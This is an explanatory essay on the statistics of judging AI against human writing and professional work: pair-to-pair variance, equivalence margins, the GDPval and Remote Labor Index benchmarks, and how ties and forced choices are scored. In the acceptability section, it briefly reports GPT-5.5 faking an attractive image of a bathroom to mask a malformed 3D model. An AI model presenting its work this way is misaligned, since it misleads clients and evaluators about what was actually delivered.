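Suppose win rates vary from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of five pairs then has a standard error of 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. With so few pairs, the standard deviation is uncertain, so statisticians multiply the standard error by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives a 95 percent interval of about plus or minus 12 points. An average of 54 percent could reflect a true win rate anywhere from 42 to 66 percent.

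The 10-point standard deviation is an assumption, but a realistic one. The splits in *I might not be human, after all* range from 48 to 69 percent, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points, and the later splits on LessWrong have a standard deviation of 8 points. At 10 points, a test would need nearly 70 pairs to have a 90 percent chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 54 percent from 50 percent, however many people read each pair.

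The same problem limits how much a crowd can tell us. Judges of the same pair tend to lean the same way, so each new vote partly repeats the earlier ones. Lee gives a standard formula in which n votes with a correlation of r between them count as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. As n grows, that number approaches 1/r and never exceeds it. A spread of 10 points between pairs implies a correlation of about 0.04, so no number of votes on one pair counts as more than about 25 independent ones. For judging Claude's writing in general, the whole quiz was therefore worth about as much as 125 readers who each saw a different pair.

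Chatbot Arena is at the other extreme, because its users bring their own prompts and rarely repeat one another's. Lee found that correlation between votes on the same prompt made almost no difference to the margins of error. Lee's 2.63/d² rule suits that kind of data, but it greatly underestimates the number of judgments needed for a test with a handful of works.

Researchers with a fixed budget should usually spend it on more works. The table shows the standard error of the average win rate for several designs, again assuming a spread of 10 points between pairs.

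| Pairs | Judges per pair | Total choices | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86,000 | 430,000 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.7 |

A thousand choices spread over 200 pairs give a much more precise answer than 430,000 choices on five pairs. But somebody has to write 200 human stories, which costs far more than finding another judge.

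### Clark's argument

Psychologists who study language have argued about this problem for decades. Herbert Clark brought it to prominence in 1973 as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", although R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* credits a 1964 paper by Coleman. Experimenters would show a few dozen words to a group of people, calculate the uncertainty from differences between the people, and then draw conclusions about language in general. Clark objected that the words were a sample too, so an effect that holds for new people might not hold for new words. The usual test checked only whether it would hold for new people. The same argument applies to faces, pictures and other materials.

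Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this kind and found that tests which ignore one source of variation can, in extreme cases, produce at least ten times as many false positives as they should. A test designed to give a false positive 5 percent of the time would then give one at least half the time.

Clark's critics replied that experimenters seldom choose their materials at random. According to a summary by Schuurman (2011), Raaijmakers and colleagues argued in 1999 that carefully matching the materials removes much of the bias, so the simpler test is often good enough. Matching helps less when the two works in a pair are new compositions. Chakrabarty and colleagues gave both sides the same brief so that neither had an easier subject, but the AI's share of quality choices still varied widely between authors, probably because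 some attempts turned out better than others.

Their main finding for fine-tuned AI holds despite Clark's objection. Their margins of error leave out differences between texts, but we can roughly allow for these by treating the 30 authors as the sample. With both groups of readers combined, the AI's average share of quality choices is 68 percent, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points. That gives a margin of error of about 5 points, compared with the 2 points they report for general readers, who cast most of the votes. Even with the wider margin, the AI's share is far above 50 percent.

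The usual remedy today is a mixed model, which estimates the variation between judges and between works together. Chakrabarty and colleagues planned to use one, with separate baselines for each reader and each prompt, but abandoned it because the calculations often failed to converge. The two-row arrangement may have caused this, because every judgment adds one win and one loss. Every reader and every prompt therefore averages exactly 50 percent, leaving no differences for the baselines to capture. A model that let the AI's lead vary from prompt to prompt would have measured the variation Clark was worried about.

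## What result would show that AI matches human quality?

To judge whether AI work is as good as human work, researchers need to choose a standard as well as measure a win rate and its margin of error. The same votes can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose judges compare 1,000 pairs of AI and human stories. They prefer the AI story in 380 pairs and the human story in 450, and they call the other 170 pairs equal.

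| Standard | Does the AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| The AI wins more than 50 percent of comparisons | No, it wins 38 percent |
| The win rate is not significantly different from 50 percent | No, it wins 46 percent when ties are left out, which is significantly lower |
| Wins plus ties exceed 50 percent | Yes, they make up 55 percent |
| The AI is not worse by more than an equivalence margin | No with a margin of 5 points, yes with a margin of 10 |
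| A client or editor would accept the AI work | Unknown, because nobody asked |

The equivalence margin is the largest shortfall from parity that the testers agree beforehand to treat as unimportant.

A win rate above 50 percent is a standard for being better than the human work. A model exactly as good as the human writers would meet it in only about half of forced-choice tests. Counting ties as wins is more lenient, because the AI can then pass even if it loses more often than it wins.

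### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show equality

When a test finds no significant difference, the works may be about equally good, or the test may have been too small to detect the difference. Suppose 50 judges compare two stories and 20 choose the AI one. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 20 percent of the time, so the difference isn't significant. But the share of all similar judges who would choose the AI story could be from about 26 to 54 percent, and at 26 percent, judges would choose the human story nearly three times as often as the AI one.

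In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, for example, trained writers preferred Claude's work 43 percent of the time when Claude had only a prompt. That isn't significantly different from 50 percent, so someone could report that Claude matched the human writers. But the margin of error reaches down to 33 percent, which would be a two-to-one preference for the humans.

This standard also makes it easier to claim a match from a small test, because small tests usually miss modest differences. A company could therefore raise its chances of announcing a match by recruiting very few judges.

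### How an equivalence test works

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The testers assume that the AI falls short by at least the margin, and they need enough evidence to reject that assumption. Medical researchers use the same logic to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one.

With a margin of 5 points, the testers must show that the AI's true win rate is above 45 percent. Suppose they accept a 5 percent risk of passing a model whose true win rate is exactly 45 percent. The observed win rate must then be at least 1.645 standard errors above 45 percent. They also want a 90 percent chance of passing a model that really is at parity, which puts 50 percent another 1.28 standard errors above the passing mark. The margin must therefore span 2.93 standard errors. With n judgments the standard error is 0.5/√n, so:

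0.05 = 2.93 × 0.5/√n

n = 2.14/0.05², or about 860

With a margin of 10 points, the same calculation gives 2.14/0.10², or about 215 judgments.

In the test with 860 judgments, the passing mark is about 47.8 percent. The AI could lose 448 of the 860 comparisons and still pass.

These numbers are for an AI that truly matches human quality. If the AI is slightly worse, its win rate is closer to the limit, and the testers need more judgments to show that the rate is above it.

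| Margin | Judgments needed if the true win rate is 48% | 50% | 52% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 21,400 | 2,380 | 860 |
| 5 points | 2,380 | 860 | 440 |
| 10 points | 335 | 215 | 150 |

These tests can show only that the AI isn't much worse. To show that it isn't much better either, the testers have to check both limits, which takes about 1,080 judgments with a 5-point margin if the AI and human work are truly equal.

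A very large test can give the opposite result from a small one. If the AI won 49 percent of 86,000 independent choices, the shortfall from 50 percent would be almost six standard errors, which is highly significant, yet well inside a 5-point margin. The AI work would be measurably worse than the human work, but by an amount the testers had agreed to ignore.

As with any win rate, the calculation is unreliable when many judges see the same few works. In the New York Times quiz, the votes recorded on LessWrong average 51 percent for the AI. If we treat the five pairs of passages as the sample and accept the same 5 percent risk, we can rule out only true averages below about 43.5 percent. The AI therefore passes with a 10-point margin but fails with a 5-point one, despite the 86,000 readers. The fine-tuned model, which trained writers preferred 58 percent of the time, passes with a 5-point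 margin because its range starts at 49 percent, even after the rough correction for agreement between judges. Claude with only a prompt fails with either margin. Nobody chose a margin before these experiments, so this is only an illustration and not a proper test.

### Who sets the margin?

There is no formula for how wide the margin should be. It depends on how much worse the work can get before somebody minds, and people with different interests will disagree. An AI company benefits from a wide margin because it makes the test easier to pass and cheaper to run, since doubling the margin cuts the number of judgments by three-quarters. A writers' union would want a narrow one. The most defensible choice is probably to ask the people who would have to use the work, such as a magazine's editors or readers, and to publish their answer before the judging starts, because testers who choose the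 margin afterwards can always find one that their result passes.

Testers could also base the acceptable shortfall on how much human writers differ from one another. If judges compare stories by pairs of working professionals, and one typically beats the other by 60 to 40, then falling 10 points short of an even split is an ordinary difference between professionals. If that shortfall proved that AI falls below the human standard, half of the professionals would fall below it too.

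In the simplest version of Thurstone's law, a win rate of 45 percent puts the AI less than a fifth of a standard deviation behind the humans, and 40 percent puts it a little over a third behind. Gaps that small can still reflect a serious flaw. A model that matched the humans except for gibberish in every twelfth story would win about 46 percent of the time, and with enough judgments it would pass with a 5-point margin. Conversely, if AI stories were identical to human ones except for one obvious typo each, nearly every judge might choose the human versions. The AI would then fail with any reasonable margin, even though an editor could easily fix the typos.

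### Parity with which humans?

Even a well-run equivalence test shows parity only with the human works in it. Suppose judges prefer an AI's stories to a student's by 2 to 1, and a prize-winning author's stories to the student's by 4 to 1. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, they will prefer the author's to the AI's by 2 to 1. The AI's win rate is 67 percent against the student, 33 percent against the author and 50 percent against some writer in between. Testers could therefore correctly report that the AI beats, matches or loses to human writers, depending on which writers they recruited.

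A well-known author can also be a weak reference if the task doesn't suit them. In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) reported a test of eight stories of around 350 words, all written to the prompt "A Demon". ChatGPT wrote four of them, and Lawrence and three other novelists, Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts and Christian Cameron, wrote the rest. The four novelists have sold about 15 million books between them.

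Visitors to Lawrence's blog guessed whether each story was written by a human or AI and gave it a star rating. The AI stories scored higher on average, and one of them had the highest rating. In a similar test two years earlier, the human stories had scored higher overall, though the scores overlapped. The visitors also couldn't tell the AI stories from the human ones. The majority was right about three stories, wrong about three, and about evenly split on the other two. One of the participating novelists got four of five guesses wrong and chose two AI stories as the best.

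None of the stories got high ratings. Five of the eight scored three stars or more, an improvement on the earlier test, when six scored three or less. Lawrence thinks the ratings weren't higher because people who follow a novelist's blog like books and tend to rate short pieces lower.

Lawrence acknowledged that the test wasn't scientifically rigorous. Flash fiction (stories of a few hundred words) is where AI does best, but it isn't the strength of the novelists in the test, who mostly write long series. Lawrence chose the form deliberately, believing that with eight novellas of 20,000 words the humans would have won every time and nobody would have learned where AI begins to compete. That is a good reason to test short stories, but it means the test compared AI near its best with novelists working outside their usual form.

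Dropout is also a problem with the votes. About 3,000 people guessed who wrote the first story, but only 1,129 rated the last. Readers who disliked the early stories may have left, so those who stayed may have been easier to please.

The blogger Ozy Brennan replied in the Thing of Things post *AIs can beat human fiction writers because humans are bad at writing fiction*. Brennan thought only one of the eight stories was competently written, and a human wrote it. They ranked one AI story and one human story joint second and called the rest "atrocious".

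Their main example was the readers' favourite, an AI story about a demon at a bus stop. It opens with the demon "idly licking the condensation as if tasting the air for secrets". Brennan's friends couldn't agree on whether the demon was licking the glass or the fog. Overripe plums, brake lights and glowing headphones follow within a few lines, and Brennan argues that these images are unrelated. Another AI story made sense from sentence to sentence but was dull. Brennan criticised the human stories just as harshly, including one in which a character "smirked with a swagger".

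Brennan is one reader and knew which stories were AI when writing the post, so their ranking is much weaker evidence about popular taste than a thousand ratings. But they criticize particular sentences, which anyone can check, and they criticize the human stories too. If they are right, the AI won a contest in which most of the entries were bad. The ratings can't rule this out, because the AI's lead doesn't show whether the stories it beat were good.

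The quality of the human reference matters most for publishing. As Thing of Things points out, readers can copy the best novels as often as they like, so there is little demand for mediocre ones. Suppose a magazine prints one submission in a hundred. An AI whose stories are, as a group, exactly as good as the human submissions has reached parity, but the editor still rejects 99 of every 100 stories it writes. If judges instead compared its stories with the best one in each issue, the AI could lose nearly every time and still write stories good enough to print.

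### Two benchmarks of professional work

Two benchmarks use paid professionals as the human reference, and the same AI models get very different scores on them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks that OpenAI built with experienced professionals from 44 occupations. Some of the occupations are creative, including editor, journalist, film editor and director, but most of the tasks involve research and writing. Each task takes a professional seven hours on average.

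For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, experts in the relevant occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred the AI's work or called the two equal. Two experts agreed 71 percent of the time. For a model near parity with professionals, chance alone would produce agreement about half the time or less, so the judgments are informative but far from unanimous.

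The test was meant to be blind, but Patwardhan and colleagues warn that the experts may sometimes have recognized the models. For instance, OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 percent, which the researchers described as approaching parity with experts. Their 2026 conference slides, also called *GDPval*, set the "parity line" at 50 percent and show a top score of about 74 percent. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, split that score into 60 percent wins and 14 percent ties, so the model was ahead of the professionals even without the ties. OpenAI's launch announcement for a later model, *Introducing GPT-5.5*, reported 84.9 percent for that model and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7.

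AI scores much lower on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. The index contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. They include product animations, architectural drawings, music, logos and video advertisements. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

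Evaluators see the client's brief, the freelancer's work and the AI's work, and give the AI one of three grades:

1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's work, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for grade 2 and is better overall than the freelancer's work.

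Three evaluators grade each project, and the AI succeeds if a majority give its work a 2 or a 3. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard lists the same scores.

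Some reports, including Jack Clark's *Import AI 464* (2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1 percent, which was the first published figure. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, and the score would have been 14.6 percent if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22. The difference hardly matters, because with 240 projects the margin of error around 15.8 percent is nearly 5 points either way.

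Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GDPval, but this doesn't show that the evaluators agree on which projects deserve to pass. Nearly every project failed, which makes agreement likely even by chance. Two evaluators who each passed 3 percent of projects at random would agree about 94 percent of the time. The researchers did take the useful precaution of auditing every AI deliverable that the evaluators had marked as a success. They expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and the failures become less obvious.

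### Harder tasks or a higher standard?

GPT-5.5 has a score on both benchmarks, which makes the contrast easier to see.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Design, video, audio, 3D models |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Do judges know which work is the AI's? | No, though they may guess | Yes |
| What counts as success | Better than or equal to the professional's work | At least as good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a client |
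| How judgments combine | Share of comparisons | Majority of three evaluators |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The professionals' work is presumably acceptable to clients, so it can't be true in general that GPT-5.5 usually beats professionals but that clients would rarely accept its work. Mazeika and colleagues also say that their success rate equals the chance of a win or tie against the human deliverable, which is what GDPval counts, so the two benchmarks have almost the same stated standard.

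In practice the Remote Labor Index is probably somewhat stricter. Its evaluators know which work is the AI's, and they must judge it as a client who asked for something specific. The majority vote can also lower a low score. If each evaluator independently passed a quarter of the projects, a majority would pass only 16 percent. The grades also have no obvious place for work that is slightly worse than the freelancer's but that a client would still accept, so work that would pass a true acceptability test may fail here.

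The failures suggest that harder tasks explain much more of the gap. At launch, the evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of AI deliverables, missing or incomplete work in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. In one kind of failure, a video lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. Such a video would fail under any plausible standard, and it would also lose a blind comparison.

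The extra hours probably matter less than the kind of work. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates on the index didn't fall as the human working time rose. The models couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. GDPval's scores also vary with the type of task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14 percent of comparisons on plain-text tasks and 48 percent on PowerPoint slides. However, the plain-text tasks also tended to come from different occupations.

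The newest results from the index show why relative progress and acceptability need separate measurements. One project asked for a new design of a client's engagement ring. The Center for AI Safety considered Fable 5's design much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were still unprofessional, and a client wouldn't have accepted the ring. Fable 5's ring might still win every forced choice against an older model's.

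Acceptability is also harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, for which it matched the human evaluators' pass rate of about 3 percent. For newer models it passed far too many projects, including 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's, when humans passed 6.3 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model it delivered to see that the model was malformed.

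### Changing the standard but not the tasks

The cleanest way to measure how the choice of standard affects the result is to apply several standards to the same work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) does this with more than 17,000 evaluations of AI output on text-based work tasks. People with experience of the job rated each response from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would see it. A 7 means the response is "minimally sufficient" without edits, an 8 means it is of average quality, and a 9 means it is superior. Anything below 7 needs editing or a fresh start.

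This study has a minimum acceptable level that doesn't depend on a particular human work. The researchers' fitted curves give the following success rates.

| Human time for the task | Minimally sufficient or better | Average or better | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 63% | 52% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 45% | 24% |

For a one-hour task, raising the standard from sufficient to average lowers the models' success rate by 11 percentage points, and raising it to superior lowers it by another 24. The same responses could therefore support a headline that AI succeeds on nearly two-thirds of such tasks or on little more than a quarter. But the combined 35-point drop is less than half the gap between GPT-5.5's scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Task length also explains little of that gap. Going from 7 hours to 29 hours, the average task lengths for those two benchmarks, lowers the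 rate of minimally sufficient responses only from about 57 to 52 percent.

These curves combine more than 40 models, many of them old or small, and Mertens and colleagues left out tasks on which they expected AI to save little time. We can't infer from these results how a current model would do on a logo or a film. The ratings also rely on evaluators imagining a manager, who might be more patient than a real one.

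Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, instead judged AI work by the criteria it would use for an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the group's regular work, including graphic design. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average, but the group would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. Asked to design a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples to follow but produced a cluttered chart, while the group's designer made a simple one.

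*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the employee standard. This result partly depends on how Epoch chooses the tasks. Epoch had earlier removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI can do well enough, the models will keep failing the remaining ones, no matter how much of Epoch's work they take over.

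## What is lost when judges cannot say "equal" or "both bad"?

In a forced-choice test, judges must pick one of two stories even if they think both are equally good or both are bad. Their picks are counted the same way as those of judges who love one story and hate the other, so the win rate doesn't show how many judges held each opinion. This is most misleading when the win rate is near 50 percent, where people are tempted to claim that AI has matched humans.

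### Three ways to reach 50 percent

Suppose 100 judges compare 50 pairs of AI and human stories, and they choose the AI story exactly half the time. This result could have at least three causes. The judges may all be guessing because the stories seem equally good. Half the judges may firmly prefer the AI's style and the other half the human writers'. Or the judges may all agree about every pair, preferring the AI story in 25 and the human story in the other 25.

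A magazine editor should respond differently in each case. If readers are guessing, the editor can buy whichever stories are cheaper. If readers differ in taste, the magazine has two audiences. If they all agree on which stories are good, the editor should pick those, regardless of who wrote them.

To tell these cases apart, the tester has to show judges the same pair twice and also compare judges with one another.

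| What the judges are doing | Same judge gives the same answer twice | Two judges give the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses | 50% | about 50% |
| Half firmly prefer AI, half firmly prefer the human | 100% | about 50% |
| Everyone agrees, and AI wins half the pairs | 100% | 100% |

Researchers often publish the rate of agreement between judges, but it can't separate the first two cases. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, two general readers agreed only 55 percent of the time on whether a prompted AI excerpt or the human excerpt paired with it was of higher quality. They may have been guessing, or had strong and opposite tastes.

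Market researchers have the same problem with food. Mark Moody, of Burke Marketing Research, gives the example of two oatmeal recipes that 250 people taste twice. The first time, 55 percent prefer recipe A. The second time, 80 people change their minds, 40 in each direction. Someone who can't taste the difference has an even chance of switching, so another 80 people probably guessed and gave the same answer twice. That makes 160 guessers, or 64 percent of the sample. Of the other 90 people, 57 prefer A and 33 prefer B. That is 63 percent to 37, a much clearer result than 55 to 45.

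Moody recommends testing for a preference only among the 170 people who gave the same answer twice. People who switched answers cancel out, so A leads by 24 people with or without them, but that lead is stronger evidence of a preference among 170 people than among 250. In 119 real tests, this method found 13 significant differences that a single comparison would have missed. Moody reports that it is common for 60 to 80 percent of tasters to be unable to tell two products apart.

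Repeating a preference test is harder with stories than with a food such as oatmeal, because readers will remember the pair and probably repeat their first choice. A reader who guessed the first time would then appear to have a consistent preference. Waiting several weeks between tests would help. Researchers could also show a new pair by the same writer and the same model to see whether each reader consistently prefers one or the other.

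### How to count a tie

When judges can call a tie, the reported result can depend on how the tester scores ties. If the AI wins 40 comparisons, loses 35 and ties 25, its win rate is about 53% when ties are excluded but 40% when they are counted as comparisons it didn't win.

| Scoring rule | AI's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 40% | 35% |
| Wins plus half the ties | 52.5% | 47.5% |
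| Ties dropped | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Wins plus ties | 65% | 60% |

An AI company could truthfully report that its model matched or beat human writers 65 percent of the time, while a writers' union could truthfully report that humans matched or beat the AI 60 percent of the time, because both figures include ties. GDPval's main score also counts wins plus ties.

In a 2010 machine translation contest, the order of two systems depended on whether ties counted as wins. People ranked English-to-Czech translations five at a time, with ties allowed. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) reports that CU-Bojar led PC-Trans by 65.6 to 62.1 percent on wins plus ties, but PC-Trans led by 49.4 to 45.0 percent on wins alone. The order changed because CU-Bojar tied 20.6 percent of its comparisons and PC-Trans only 12.7 percent.

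Bojar and colleagues recommend dropping ties. With ties dropped, the published figures work out to 56.7 percent for CU-Bojar and 56.6 percent for PC-Trans, so the two systems were practically level. Bojar and colleagues also warn that counting ties as wins can inflate the scores of systems that resemble one another. The same could happen in a comparison of several AI models with similar prose styles.

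How testers handle ties can also distort a significance test. Quirk's, a market research magazine, describes three ways to handle "no preference" answers: split them evenly, split them in proportion to the other votes, or drop them. A proportional split gives the AI the same 53.3 percent as dropping ties, but it counts the 25 undecided judges as if they had chosen. In a test ten times as large, coin tosses would produce a lead this big among the 750 decisive votes about 7 percent of the time. With the same answers, counting all 1,000 votes lowers that figure to below 4 percent, which is under the usual 5 percent threshold for significance.

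Dropping ties avoids that mistake but can make a trivial difference look important. A model with 4 wins, 3 losses and 993 ties would score 57 percent. Publishing all three counts solves most of these problems, because readers can count ties however they prefer.

### Two models of ties

The Bradley-Terry model does not account for ties. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) notes that researchers commonly count each tie as half a win and half a loss. Statisticians have also extended the model to predict ties. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) gives two of these extensions, which are easier to compare when rewritten using d, the gap between the two works' scores.

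Davidson's model, from 1970, gives the chance of a tie:

P(tie) = ν / (ν + exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2))

The number ν (the Greek letter nu) represents how readily judges call ties. When two works have equal scores, a ν of 1 means that a third of comparisons end in a tie. Ties become rarer as the gap between the scores grows.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, uses a threshold, t:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − t)))

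A judge chooses A or B only if it seems better than the other by more than a threshold, t. Every other comparison is a tie.

Suppose judges would choose A over B by 2 to 1 if they had to pick, and 30 percent would call a tie if allowed.

| | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 67% | – | 33% | 67% |
| Davidson | 47% | 30% | 23% | 67% |
| Rao and Kupper | 50% | 30% | 20% | 71% |

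The models give different predictions of how the undecided judges would split if forced to choose. According to *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), Davidson started from the principle that the ratio of wins to losses should depend only on the strengths of the two works. A tie option therefore takes votes from both sides in proportion, and the undecided judges would split 2 to 1 like the other judges. In Rao and Kupper's model, the undecided judges are the ones who see little difference, so they would split only about 17 to 13, and dropping their votes exaggerates A's lead.

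### What arena users mean by a draw

Both models assume that ties are most common when two works are close in quality. Lee found that pattern in votes from Chatbot Arena. For pairs of AI models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4 percent, but it rose to 21.1 percent for pairs whose win rate was within 10 points of 50 percent. Across all these pairs, the tie rate correlated with the size of the lead at −0.575.

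Lee also calculated how ties affect the number of votes a test needs. One of the closer contests would need 186 votes if ties are dropped, 300 if they are split evenly and 385 if they are counted against one model. The figure of 300 is probably too high. Splitting ties shrinks the lead but also makes the votes vary less, and Lee seems not to have accounted for this. If 21 percent of votes are ties, about 235 votes should be enough to get 186 decisive ones.

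In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that a draw depends more on the question than on the models. They studied about 160,000 arena votes on text, search and image tasks, and 30 to 40 percent of them were draws. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions from 0 to 5 for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37 percent more likely for the easiest questions and 35 percent more likely for the most objective ones. If two models are asked for the capital of France, both will probably say Paris, even if one is much better at everything else.

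Tang and colleagues then tested whether draws help predict later votes. A rating system normally moves two models' ratings closer together after a draw. When the researchers left the ratings unchanged after draws, the predictions became more accurate in 11 of 12 tests, but the gains were small. With Elo ratings on the search data, accuracy rose from 43.9 to 45.0 percent.

Their data also showed almost no link between draws and how close two models' ratings were. Draws were only 4 to 11 percent less likely even in the most unequal tenth of pairings. This need not contradict Lee, because statistical models of ties predict only a weak link unless the gap is large. If equal models draw 35 percent of the time, Davidson's model predicts 32 percent, about a tenth less, for two models 200 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger one wins about three-quarters of the decisive votes. Many of Lee's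 pairs were much more lopsided, so the effect would have been easier to see.

If easy tasks cause ties, testers can change the score by changing the tasks. Suppose an AI wins 60 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 20. The testers then add 100 tasks so easy that every one ends in a tie. The AI's score falls from 70 to 60 percent if ties count as half a win, but rises from 80 to 90 percent if they count as full wins. With ties dropped, it stays at 75 percent.

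Draws were less common for the most subjective questions. Tang and colleagues suggest this may be because creative tasks provoke stronger reactions. A tie option might therefore matter less for stories and pictures, although people also state preferences when neither option is better.

### Identical potato chips

Sensory scientists, who study how people respond to food and other products, have tested this with placebo pairs, which are two samples of the same product. They ask people which sample they prefer and include "no preference" as an answer. If people used that answer whenever it applied, nearly everyone would choose it.

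Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, ran preference tests with more than 2,000 people. When Americans compared identical potato chips, only about 30 percent chose "no preference." Moving that option on the answer sheet made no significant difference, but offering two or three versions of it raised the share to as much as 60 percent. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans.

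Two chips are never perfectly alike, so some of these preferences may have been real. Juice is more uniform, but the results were similar. In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) gave 96 Americans and 192 Japanese people identical samples of grapefruit juice. Only 24 percent of the Americans and 9 percent of the Japanese said they had no preference.

These habits could easily distort a comparison between countries. If everyone else split evenly, each juice would be "as good as or better than" the other for 62 percent of the Americans but only 54.5 percent of the Japanese. A company testing AI stories in both countries could find the same gap and think Americans were more impressed by AI.

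People may invent a preference because the question implies that there is a difference. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2008) found that most people reported preferences between identical samples of chips, orange juice and cookies. Asking how much they liked each sample reduced these false preferences only slightly.

Placebo pairs, in which both samples are identical, can help explain a 50 percent win rate without showing anyone the same pair twice. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) compares the answers for a real pair with an "identicality norm", the pattern of answers for a placebo pair. Suppose 200 people split 70–60–70 on a placebo pair, with 60 reporting no preference, and another 200 split 90–20–90 on a real pair. The real pair has no overall winner, but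 far fewer people report no preference, which suggests that many people do prefer one sample but disagree about which. Christensen and colleagues warn that an earlier version of this test gave too many false positives unless the norm came from a very large sample.

Literary tests can't use two identical stories as a placebo because readers would notice at once. Researchers could instead use two stories that the same model wrote from the same prompt. One might be better than the other, but researchers could still measure how readily judges say "equal" when neither writer has an advantage.

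### Should judges have to choose?

Forced choice has a long history in product testing. The standards body ASTM allows it even though some people will pick a sample at random. Defenders of forced choice worry that a tie option lets lazy judges avoid deciding, that people differ in how readily they use it, and that researchers lose useful information when hesitant judges don't have to choose.

Removing the tie option doesn't make careless judges read the stories. Suppose 80 judges read carefully and 60 percent of them prefer the AI story, while another 20 judges don't read at all. If everyone has to choose, the 20 will probably split evenly and pull the AI story's win rate down to 58 percent. If they call a tie and the tester drops ties, the rate stays at 60 percent. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that votes from judges who don't care are often impossible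 to distinguish from arbitrary votes on two close answers. It suggests asking judges to explain their choices, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did. The main risk of a tie option is that careful readers will also use it when a little more thought would have given them a preference.

Differences between judges are a stronger argument for forcing a choice. Bojar and colleagues found that some people call ties far more often than others, and the juice experiment found a difference between countries. Forced choice removes this problem from the data, but it records some guesses as preferences. Dropping ties also reduces the problem, but it gives people who call many ties less influence on the result.

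The argument about lost information has some support. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (Lam, King and colleagues, 2018), 90 people compared similar chips and fruit drinks using three methods. Individuals often contradicted themselves from one method to the next, but the group preferred the saltier chips and the sweeter drink every time, so unreliable individual answers can still produce a reliable group result. Rafal Mantiuk and colleagues also found that forced choice gave the most precise results of four ways to judge image quality, but they did not compare it with a version that allowed ties.

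Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods*, compared forced choice with a version that added a "not sure" button, and reported that the button improved performance. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) cites earlier research that found the button also reduced stress and fatigue. These experiments involved image quality, which people may judge more consistently than literary merit, so we can't assume that the same would happen with stories.

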